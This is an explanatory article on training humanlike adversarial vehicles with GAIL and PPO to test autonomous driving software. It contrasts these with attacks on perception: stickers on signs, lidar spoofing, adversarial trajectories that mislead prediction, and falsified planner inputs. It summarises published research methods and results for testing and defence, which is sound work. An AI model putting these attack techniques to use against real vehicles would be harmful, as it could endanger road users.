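# Generative adversarial imitation learning for adversarial driving behaviour against autonomous vehicles

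## Adversarial driving in simulation: the vehicles, the task and the terms

In research on autonomous vehicles, adversarial driving means using one simulated car to create difficult situations for another. The first car cuts in, brakes hard or drives too close, while the second runs the autonomous driving software that engineers want to test. The test is informative only if the first car drives roughly as people do, because ramming the second car reveals little about its software. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is one way to keep the driving humanlike. A program learns to drive from recorded traffic and earns reward whenever a classifier mistakes its driving for the recorded driving.

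### Why testers generate danger

Dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a rate of about one crash every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan. Fatal crashes are rarer still, and Liu and Feng (2022, preprint) use a figure of about 100 million miles per fatality. A few hours of highway recordings will therefore contain many lane changes but quite possibly no crashes.

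*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, concluded that autonomous vehicles would need millions of test miles, and possibly billions, before their record on deaths and injuries could prove they were safe. Fleets have now reached the lower part of that range. The robotaxi operator Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That distance is ample for measuring frequent events such as insurance claims, but not deaths. At the average rate for human drivers, it would involve about two deaths, too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a developer with new software has to start the count again.

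The rarity of dangerous events also makes it hard for a neural network to learn from them. A network improves by following a gradient, a direction of improvement estimated from a batch of samples. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, suppose that a small share $q$ of the samples is safety-critical and that the rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average. They prove, with a further independence assumption, that an estimate from all samples has at least $1/q$ times the variance of an estimate that counts only the critical ones. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. They add that the critical samples must include near misses, since the network needs examples of avoiding failure as well as of failure itself.

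Testers create dangerous situations deliberately. According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2025), the field turned in 2017 from road mileage to scenario-based testing, in which engineers extract or construct particular traffic situations. They can stage these on public roads, on closed tracks or in simulation. An adversary that learns by trial and error needs a great many collisions, so it has to be trained in simulation.

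### A cut-in on the highway

Picture a highway with two lanes in each direction. The **vehicle under test**, the autonomous vehicle whose decisions the researchers want to challenge, travels in the right lane at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Slightly ahead in the left lane, at 24 metres per second, is the **adversarial vehicle**, which researchers have trained to cause it trouble. The adversarial vehicle moves right, into the space in front. Every other car is **background traffic**. (Papers often call one of the two main cars "ego", but they disagree about which.)

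The danger of the manoeuvre depends mostly on the gap and the closing speed, which here is 6 metres per second. With a closing speed $v$ and a gap $g$, the vehicle under test must brake at $v^2/(2g)$ or more to avoid contact, if it reacts at once and the other car holds its speed. A gap of 12 metres therefore requires gentle braking of 1.5 m/s², while a gap of 4 metres requires hard braking of 4.5 m/s².

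Liu and colleagues built a test from the same two quantities, gap and relative speed. They took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded each combination of the two by comparing the braking it requires with the braking of human drivers. In the test, the other car changes lane at constant speed along a fixed curve. The open-source driving software Autoware.Universe avoided a collision in all 36 cut-in cases, mostly by braking more cautiously than necessary, but it failed 8 of the 14 skills in the full test. In a simulated town where the researchers had trained background vehicles to make adversarial manoeuvres, they estimated its crash rate at about 3 per thousand miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate.

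These results are a reason to try a more sophisticated cut-in, but they do not prove that it alone would have made the software fail, because the town has roundabouts and signalled intersections. A car on a fixed curve never responds to the vehicle under test, whereas a learned adversary can wait beside it, match its speed, and brake after merging.

### State, action, policy and reward

At each time step $t$, the simulator is in a **state** $s_t$, which consists of the positions, speeds and lanes of the cars. The adversarial vehicle takes an **action** $a_t$, a combination of acceleration and steering. Its **policy** $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. For instance, when the adversarial vehicle is ten metres ahead of the vehicle under test, it might steer right with high probability and stay in lane with low probability. After the vehicle acts, the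 simulator moves all the cars and produces the next state. The vehicle under test is part of the adversary's environment, so a policy trained against one driving system may fail against another.

After each step the adversarial vehicle receives a number, the **reward** $r_t$. What it learns to maximise is the **discounted return**, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

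$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 on contact with the vehicle under test and 0 otherwise, and the policy acts ten times a second. A collision three seconds away is then worth $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$ if the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only about 0.04 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. With the lower value, a manoeuvre that takes several seconds to set up earns little discounted reward.

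### Proximal policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. A common choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each round of training, the current policy drives in the simulator for a while, and the algorithm then estimates an **advantage** $\hat A_t$ for each action taken, which is how much higher the return was than it usually is from that state. If a cut-in brought more reward than usual, its advantage is positive and the update should make it more probable.

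The risk is overdoing it. The estimates come from a limited batch of driving, and a large change on the strength of them can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each action with the old one and maximises a clipped objective:

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

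Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ for the average over the batch, and "clip" for limiting the ratio $\rho_t$ to the interval between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon = 0.2$, making the successful cut-in more probable raises the objective until the increase reaches 20 per cent, after which the objective is flat. For an action that turned out badly, the gain stops once the action is 20 per cent less probable. Because the formula takes the minimum, the full penalty still applies if an update has made a bad action more probable.

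Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, none of which involved driving. They scaled the scores so that an untrained random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty on large policy changes, though one task accounts for much of that drop.

### Copying drivers, and why the copy drifts

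PPO needs a reward, and nobody has a formula for "drives like a person". Behavioural cloning does without one. It starts from **demonstrations**, recorded human driving cut into pairs of situation and action, and fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\min_\theta\; -\!\!\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Problems arise when the clone drives by itself. If it steers a little too far left, it may put two wheels over the lane marking. The recorded drivers were rarely in that position, so the data contain almost no examples of how to get back. The clone's next action is therefore close to a guess, and it may carry the car further out.

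Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the human visited can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own driving. If errors did not compound, the total would be $T\epsilon$. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the one in PPO.) At one error per thousand decisions and ten decisions a second, the policy could make up to 10 mistakes in ten seconds of driving instead of 0.1.

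Real cloned policies may do better than that bound, but experiments on highway recordings show the same weakness. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), GAIL policies were the only learned policies that stayed on the road for extended stretches, and giving a cloned policy a memory of earlier steps did not fix this. The weakness persists, and *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats low error on held-out recordings as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

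Ross and colleagues address this by letting the learner drive, asking the human what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the data. This is impossible with drivers whom a drone filmed years ago. GAIL doesn't need these answers because it lets the policy drive in a simulator and judges the resulting situations and actions. According to *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2022), GAIL's error grows only in proportion to the length of the drive, but the method requires simulator runs.

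### Two contests under one name

The "adversarial" in GAIL comes from generative adversarial networks. In these, one network generates synthetic data while a second, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real data (Song, Ye and colleagues, *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). GAIL replaces the generator with a driving policy, and its discriminator tries to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The two compete during training whether or not the policy is learning to act against another vehicle.

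The other contest is between the adversarial vehicle and the vehicle under test. Either contest can occur without the other. A GAIL driver is hostile only if its training data or its reward makes it so. If it is trained on ordinary commuters, it should keep its distance and brake for merging cars. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) accordingly lists GAIL traffic models under reactive traffic, separately from adversarial traffic. PPO with a reward for collisions can produce a hostile driver without a discriminator.

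### Recordings, simulators and stand-in drivers

GAIL imitates whichever drivers appear in its training recordings. Much of the early work used NGSIM, a set of trajectories from a US traffic programme of the 2000s. Ransiek and colleagues leave it out of their comparison of datasets because its quality no longer meets current standards. This matters for GAIL because a policy that imitates noisy trajectories may learn measurement error as if it were driving style. The highD dataset holds 16.5 hours of drone recordings from six sites on German highways, at 25 frames a second. INTERACTION offers 10 hours from 11 sites, chosen for encounters in which drivers have to respond to one another. Its full title includes the word "adversarial" in yet another sense, to describe the motion of real people.

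Two simulators, highway-env and CARLA, recur in this research. Highway-env is a lightweight simulator for highway decisions, and its surrounding cars follow rules. CARLA simulates urban driving and also models cameras and other sensors. Highway-env is often sufficient for a cut-in, where the difficulty lies in how the vehicles move. CARLA's realism is also limited. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA benchmarks on the grounds that game-engine images and a small set of scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

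The vehicle under test also needs a driver. Commercial driving systems are slow to run and rarely available for this purpose, so researchers often use a **surrogate driver**, a simple driving model that stands in for the real system. The usual choices are two sets of rules. For car following, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets the acceleration from the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed. MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", determines when to change lane, taking into account the braking that the change would cause.

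Using IDM to control the car under test is convenient, but it limits what a collision shows. In its basic form, IDM responds to the car ahead in its own lane, so it begins to brake for a cut-in only once the adversarial vehicle counts as that car. A system that predicts lane changes could brake earlier. A collision with an IDM car therefore may not carry over to a commercial system, which needs a separate test. IDM could also understate the risk of collision, since Ransiek and colleagues observe that rule-based cars tend to be too accommodating and often stop to avoid one. They also observe that cars replaying a recording seem more aggressive than the recorded drivers were, because they never give way.

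### Three routes to an adversarial driver

With these pieces, researchers can build an adversarial vehicle that still drives more or less like a person in three ways.

- **Imitate selected dangerous driving.** They pick out the tightest cut-ins from the recordings and train GAIL on those alone. People really did drive like that, which is the attraction, but the rarity of danger keeps the supply small.
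- **Imitate a labelled style.** They sort the recorded drivers into styles, such as aggressive or cautious, and train a policy to reproduce the one they ask for. Much then depends on the labels, and an aggressive driver in general need not be a problem for the vehicle under test in particular.
- **Imitate ordinary driving and add an adversarial reward.** The policy earns one reward for resembling human drivers and another for approaching or hitting the vehicle under test. It can discover cut-ins that no recording contains, and how human they look depends on the weight of each reward.

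## How attacks through driving differ from attacks on perception

An adversarial vehicle can cause problems for the vehicle under test only by moving. The better-known attacks on autonomous vehicles give the software false information, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign or shining a laser into a sensor. Researchers call both kinds "adversarial attacks", and their equations are sometimes nearly the same, but the attacks expose different weaknesses, which need different fixes.

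### From the sensors to the brakes

In the cut-in example, the vehicle under test records the scene with cameras and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, including a car slightly ahead in the left lane. Prediction software estimates where that car will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a response, such as gentle braking, and the controller converts it into commands for the brakes, throttle and steering.

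The true traffic situation at time $t$ is $s_t$, and the software passes its estimate, $\hat s_t$, to the planner. A **perception-level attack** makes $\hat s_t$ differ from $s_t$, so the software may report an obstacle on a clear road or miss one that is there. A **behaviour-level attack** changes $s_t$ itself. For example, the adversarial vehicle moves into a gap, which creates a problem for the planner even if $\hat s_t$ is exactly right.

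Prediction is hard to place in either category. A forecast concerns the future, so it can be wrong even when every position and speed in $\hat s_t$ is correct.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The classic perception-level experiment is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They wanted a neural network to read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and they looked for a pattern of stickers that would work from many distances and angles. In simplified form, they solved

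$$\min_{\delta}\;\lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[J\big(f(x+T(M\delta)),\,y^{*}\big)\Big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the mask $M$ confines it to sticker-shaped areas of the sign. The first term acts as an image budget by penalising large changes. The second term averages $J$ over many photographs $x$, where $J$ measures how far the network $f$ is from giving the wrong label $y^*$. The function $T$ fits the stickers to the sign's angle in each photograph. The full version also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

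In stationary tests at 15 combinations of distance and angle, the best stickers produced the wrong label every time. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone camera on the car, and the network misread 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames. But they had built the network themselves, had full access to it, and cropped each image by hand around the sign. The labels did not affect any car's braking.

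Attacks were much less successful in later tests on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign-hiding attacks on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, a success rate of 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. The two exceptions are still worrying, because one attack could defeat a particular function of a particular car every time.

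One likely reason for the low rate is that once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas one who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments, all independent (real video frames are not). A hiding attack with a 90 per cent chance of working at each moment then succeeds overall with probability $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$. A false sign that the car has only a 10 per cent chance of detecting at each moment succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50–90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even though the attacker had full access to the network.

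### False echoes for lidar

Lidar, by contrast, is vulnerable because it accepts light that arrives at the right moment, wherever the light came from. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that an attacker can therefore alter the readings without touching the sensor or its software. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), the earliest demonstrations created fake points by relaying pulses from elsewhere, and later work could put the points at different places, even very close to the victim.

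A more recent target is localisation, in which a vehicle estimates its position by matching lidar scans to a map. In experiments with real ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in each of the three popular localisation algorithms it tested. That is wider than a typical lane, so a car could be in the wrong lane or off the road while its estimated position was exactly on its planned path. The figure measures error in estimated position, not how often cars would crash.

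A false sensor reading leads to a crash only after several more steps. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, traces these steps for lidar attacks that remove an object from view. The lidar must miss the object, and its reading must outweigh those of the other sensors when the software combines them. The survey also lists conditions for a collision, such as high continuity and a nearby target. An attack that succeeds at the sensor can still fail at any later step, much as the sign attacks failed in commercial cars.

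### A search for harmful manoeuvres

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks made by driving a car near the victim, without stickers or a laser. The paper's program, Acero, controls one car in the CARLA simulator and searches for manoeuvres that make another car break a safety rule. The vehicle under test ran either openpilot, a driver-assistance system, or Autoware, which is meant to drive without human intervention in defined areas. Acero does not use GAIL or human demonstrations.

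The search works one command at a time. Acero tries a set of accelerations and steering angles, watches the result of each in the simulator, and rewinds after each trial. It then keeps the command that leaves the vehicle under test with the smallest safety margin. For rules about collisions, the margin is

$$m=\frac{g}{v}-\tau,$$

where $g$ is the gap, $v$ is the closing speed, and $\tau$ is the time the vehicle needs to stop, plus a human reaction time in the case of openpilot. For rules about staying in lane, the margin is the distance to the edge of the lane.

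Seven constraints prevent the adversarial vehicle from ramming the vehicle under test. It must obey signals and speed limits, keep to the correct side of the road, leave a safe distance when following or changing lanes, and avoid contact with other road users. It may not brake and accelerate at the same time, and it may use at most 60 per cent of full throttle, brake or steering. If the vehicle under test crashes, it therefore hits something other than the adversarial vehicle.

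Acero found 341 violations in 7,000 simulated tests, a rate of 4.9 per cent. Openpilot had 219 in 2,000 tests and Autoware had 122 in 5,000, but these rates are not directly comparable because the two systems were tested against different rules. Collisions made up 250 of the violations. In the other 91, openpilot left its lane without hitting anything. Acero never got Autoware to enter a forbidden area, because Autoware fixes its route before departure and does not change it for traffic.

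The researchers grouped the successful attacks into 28 clusters of similar trajectories and looked for the cause of each by hand.

| Cause | Openpilot | Autoware | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The adversarial vehicle blocked the sensors' view | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Perception or prediction went wrong with a clear view | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| The planner failed although perception was correct | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In most clusters, the attacker only drove, but the software still formed a false or incomplete picture of its surroundings. In one case, the adversarial vehicle braked in front of openpilot, hid a bend in the road for about a second, and then turned away. Openpilot continued straight into a wall. In another, Autoware correctly identified both a moving car and a parked police car. When the moving car passed the police car, Autoware transferred the moving car's predicted path to the police car, expected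 the police car to turn away, and hit it.

These are mixed cases, in which the attacker uses driving to disrupt the perception or prediction of the vehicle under test. They do not fit the strict definition of a behaviour-level attack, which requires that vehicle to perceive the movement correctly. More cameras would help against many of them, as Song and colleagues note for blocked views.

### Why perfect perception is not enough

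Suppose that the vehicle under test had flawless perception, so that $\hat s_t=s_t$ at every moment. The stickers and false echoes would stop working, and so would the manoeuvres that only hide something. The cut-in would remain. With a closing speed of 6 metres per second and a gap of 1.5 metres, the vehicle under test must brake at $6^2/(2\times1.5)=12$ m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. Knowing the gap to the millimetre does not lengthen it. The vehicle could have left more room earlier, but that is a decision about what the other driver might do, and perception alone cannot make it. (Whether any response could have prevented a given crash is a separate question, which comes later.)

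The Acero results support the same point only weakly. Autoware's planner failed with correct perception in 5 of the 28 clusters, but 3 of those came from one badly chosen setting, whose default value of zero switched off a step that plans deceleration for obstacles. When the researchers changed the setting and replayed one of the attacks, Autoware avoided the crash. Neither poor perception nor this setting explains the failures in the other two clusters.

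Experiments with surrogate drivers separate attacks through driving from attacks on perception more cleanly. In a simulator such as highway-env, a car under IDM control normally receives the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the simulator, without a camera or lidar. Any collision that an adversarial vehicle causes there must come from the car's decisions or from the physics of the encounter. However, such an experiment cannot reveal failures caused by blocked views, which were behind nearly half of Acero's clusters.

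### The two kinds of attack compared

| | Perception-level attack | Behaviour-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The situation that the software reports | The real movement of another road user |
| What limits the attacker | The size and position of the image change, or the need to reach a sensor with a signal | Grip, acceleration and road space, and also traffic law or human likeness if the driving must look plausible |
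| How long it lasts | A sticker stays in place, while false echoes last only as long as the signal | Usually the few seconds of an encounter |
| Dependence on the victim's replies | None for a sticker, some for a signal that must follow a moving sensor | High, because each time the victim brakes or swerves, the attacker's next useful move changes |
| Knowledge needed | Preferably the recognition network itself, since attacks built on a substitute often fail | The victim's position and speed, and usually many simulated trials against its software or a surrogate |
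| Defences | Comparing sensors, remembering earlier detections, more robust recognition | Larger margins, better prediction, a better planner, retraining against adversarial drivers |

An attack through driving depends on how the victim reacts, which is the main reason to train a policy instead of storing a list of commands. Acero accounts for the victim's reactions during its search, but it produces a fixed list. When Song and colleagues replayed one attack from each cluster with random errors of up to 5 per cent in the commands, only about a quarter of the runs still succeeded. Changing the weather also made most of them fail. A learned policy can in principle adjust when the victim brakes earlier than expected.

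A defence against one kind of attack may also be useless against the other. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares a vehicle's lidar scan with those of its neighbours. An attacker can typically spoof only one vehicle at a time, so a false obstacle appears in one scan and is missing from the others. The method correctly detected each attack pattern in a CARLA simulation. It would not help against a car that cuts in, because that car would appear in the neighbours' scans too.

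The constraints also differ. Attacks on perception limit how much an image changes so that people overlook the change. For an adversarial vehicle, a small departure from normal driving may be physically impossible, while a large one, such as a firm lane change, may be ordinary. Acero uses rules about law and safety, but these do not ensure that a person would drive that way. A human driving prior (a policy trained to imitate recorded drivers) can address this gap.

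### Real movements that mislead a forecast

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attack the vehicle's predictions of where other cars will go. In their attack, another car follows a slightly altered path, which the vehicle under test sees correctly but which causes it to mispredict where that car will go next. To find such paths, they took recorded trajectories and shifted each point by at most 1 metre, roughly the most that a car can move within its lane. They kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in the recordings. Within those limits, an optimiser searched for the path that would produce the largest prediction error.

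They tested ten combinations of prediction model and dataset, with 100 scenes from each dataset. The attacks increased the average distance between predicted and actual positions by 167 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the forecast was off by more than half a lane (1.85 metres) in the chosen direction. Attacks were less effective when the same path had to mislead every forecast for three seconds rather than a single forecast. On one urban dataset, this reduced the share of errors above half a lane from 53.6 per cent to 22 per cent.

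In one example, a car beside the vehicle under test stayed in its lane but followed a path shifted by up to half a metre. The average sideways error in the forecast of its path rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the forecast path crossed that of the vehicle under test. Under the planning rules of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, the vehicle under test would have braked at 12 m/s² for a lane change that the other car never made. The researchers also reproduced the attack on Apollo itself in a simulator.

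Driving a path that misleads an autonomous vehicle's trajectory prediction counts as an attack through driving, because a real car would have to follow the path and the sensors would report it correctly. Unlike a dangerous cut-in, it poses no direct threat, and a perfect forecast would remove the problem. Most of the evidence comes from altered recordings, in which the surrounding drivers cannot react to the new path. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle dynamics to generate the paths and reported that, in simulation, the resulting prediction errors could lead an autonomous vehicle off the road or into other vehicles.

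Defences for prediction cause some errors in normal traffic. Adversarial paths tend to change acceleration often, and Zhang and colleagues built a detector on this pattern. It caught 88 per cent of adversarial paths but also flagged 27 per cent of normal ones. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Cao, Xu and colleagues had better results from training the prediction network on adversarial examples, which improved performance by 46 per cent on adversarial data and worsened it by 3 per cent on clean data.

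### Winning by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) separates confusion from physical obstruction better than any of the driving studies, although its experiment does not involve cars. In one of its games, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another that is supposed to block it. The researchers kept the runner's well-trained policy fixed and used PPO to train a new blocker against it, with a reward for winning. They could observe the runner's actions but had no access to its network.

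The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. The runner lost these games even though its perception was perfect in the sense used above, since it received the exact positions of its opponent's joints.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's movements from the runner by giving it a fixed, typical starting position in place of the blocker's real one. The runner won 99 per cent of games against the adversarial blocker, but did worse than before against a normal blocker, as expected when it cannot see its opponent. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by physically obstructing it.

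A similar test in a driving simulator could sort the cases in this section by hiding the adversarial vehicle from the vehicle under test. If the vehicle under test then drives more safely, the attack works by confusing it, as with the fake lane change. If it crashes more often, the adversarial vehicle is a real physical danger, as in a tight cut-in.

There are two obstacles to applying the result to traffic. First, the robots' game is zero-sum, meaning one side wins exactly what the other loses, whereas drivers mostly cooperate. Gleave and colleagues avoided driving for this reason, and remark that in cooperative games even the best possible policy may be exploitable. For example, a driver who always yields to avoid a crash can be held up by anyone willing to push in. Second, the equivalent of lying on the ground would be driving that no person does. A strong enough naturalness reward, which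 the adversarial vehicle receives for staying close to the human driving prior, should prevent this.

Retraining gave the runner only partial protection. After it was retrained against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new blocker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first originally had. The new blocker had to trip the runner physically, which suggests that retraining had removed some of the confusion.

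### Imitation learning that alters the input

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, combine imitation learning with PPO to make driving policies crash. That sounds close to GAIL with an adversarial reward, but their attacker does not drive. In the notation used above, it changes the input to the driving policy:

$$\hat s_t=s_t+u_t\,\delta_t,\qquad \lVert\delta_t\rVert_\infty\le\eta,\qquad \sum_t u_t\le\Gamma.$$

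The switch $u_t$ is 1 when the attacker intervenes and 0 otherwise. The false addition $\delta_t$ can change each number in the input by at most $\eta$, and the attacker can intervene at most $\Gamma$ times in a run. The input consists of the speed and heading of the vehicle under test, and the distance, angle, speed and direction of up to six nearby vehicles. The nearby vehicles still follow the ordinary rules of SUMO, a traffic simulator. The attack changes only the numbers that describe them, and the vehicle under test then accelerates or brakes for a situation that does not exist.

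Another difference is that the 2025 method imitates earlier attacks, not human driving. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) had trained an adversary to inject false inputs only at critical moments. For the 2025 method, the researchers collected successful attacks by earlier models of this type and trained an "expert" on them by behavioural cloning. These demonstrations show when and how to falsify the input. The researchers then used PPO to train a new attacker, which is penalised for departing from the expert. The penalty shrinks as the attacker improves.

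With at most four interventions and $\eta=0.05$, the cloned expert alone caused a collision in 51 per cent of left turns at a junction without traffic lights, and in 16 per cent of merges onto a main road. In this setting, the full method raised the collision rate by more than 10 per cent over PPO without an expert. But the experiments include no cameras, lidar or perception software, and the attacker changes the policy's input directly, so they don't show how anyone could make such changes in a real car.

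The attack in *Sharpening the Spear* is in effect a perception-level attack, because the planner receives false information while the traffic stays the same. Its limit $\eta$ resembles the 1-metre limit in the work of Zhang and colleagues, since both bound changes to a list of numbers, but a car would have to drive the path that Zhang and colleagues compute. The collision rates in *Sharpening the Spear* therefore do not show how often a humanlike adversarial driver could make the same policies crash.

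## How GAIL learns to drive from recorded traffic

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) and tested it on simulated robots and simple control problems. Stanford researchers applied it to highway traffic a year later.

### One round of training

GAIL needs demonstrations, a simulator, a policy network and a discriminator network. Both networks start with random parameters. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

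1. The current policy drives in the simulator for a while, and the program stores each situation together with the action taken in it.
2. The discriminator receives a mixture of these generated pairs and pairs from the recordings, and a gradient step makes it slightly better at telling them apart.
3. The program converts the discriminator's output for each generated pair into a reward, which is high if the pair looks like a recorded one.
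4. A reinforcement learning step makes the actions that led to more reward more probable.

Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the last step. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that also limits how far the policy can change in one update. GAIL needs reinforcement learning because the simulator sits between the generator and the discriminator, and the algorithm treats the simulator as a black box with no gradient. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the generator can follow the discriminator's gradient directly.

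The discriminator has to keep learning because the policy's faults change. An early policy may weave across its lane, which is easy to detect. Once the policy stops weaving, the discriminator must detect a subtler difference, such as following too closely, or the policy has nothing further to learn from.

### The objective

Papers disagree about the sign of the discriminator's output. Here, as in Ho and Ermon's paper, $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the policy, and the reward is $-\log D(s,a)$. The full objective is

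$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

The symbol $\pi_E$ stands for the human drivers' policy, which is known only through the recordings. The discriminator raises the first two terms by giving values near 1 to generated pairs and near 0 to recorded ones. The policy lowers the first term by producing pairs that the discriminator classifies as recorded.

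The last term contains the entropy $H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, which measures how varied the policy's actions are in a given situation. A positive weight $\lambda$ encourages variety. In practice the term is often omitted. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in eight of their nine tasks, and in the ninth a weight of 0.001 helped slightly.

To see what the policy is learning to copy, one needs the **occupancy measure**, which records how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action:

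$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

The sum counts visits to situation $s$, giving later visits less weight, and the factor in front is the probability of taking action $a$ there. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns the counts into shares that add up to 1. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so a policy that matched the human occupancy measure perfectly would be the human policy.

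For a fixed driving policy, the best possible discriminator compares the two shares:

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

With this discriminator, the first two terms of the objective equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on imitation with several agents, still describes GAIL this way.

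Ho and Ermon derived GAIL's objective from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a cost function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time they adjust the cost function. Faster methods limit the cost function to a weighted sum of hand-picked features, so they can fail to imitate drivers who care about anything else. GAIL avoids the repeated solving and doesn't need hand-picked features.

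Matching the recorded state-action pairs exactly is neither possible nor desirable. Positions and speeds are continuous, so a recording contains almost none of the pairs that human drivers could produce, and exact matching would rule out all the others. A discriminator network gives similar values to similar pairs, so an unrecorded pair can still score well if it is close to recorded ones.

### Why matching occupancy limits drift

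GAIL avoids much of the drift of cloned policies because it scores the situations the policy itself reaches. If the car has two wheels over the lane marking, it generates state-action pairs that rarely occur in the recordings. The discriminator gives these pairs values near 1, so their reward is close to 0. The steering error that led there therefore has a low return, and the next update makes it less likely. The policy can also learn that steering back raises the reward again.

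The occupancy measure makes the argument more precise. Let $c(s,a)$ be any cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 whenever a wheel is over the marking and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy, with later costs discounted, is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all pairs. Then

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c]\Big|=\Big|\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\big)c(s,a)\Big|\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

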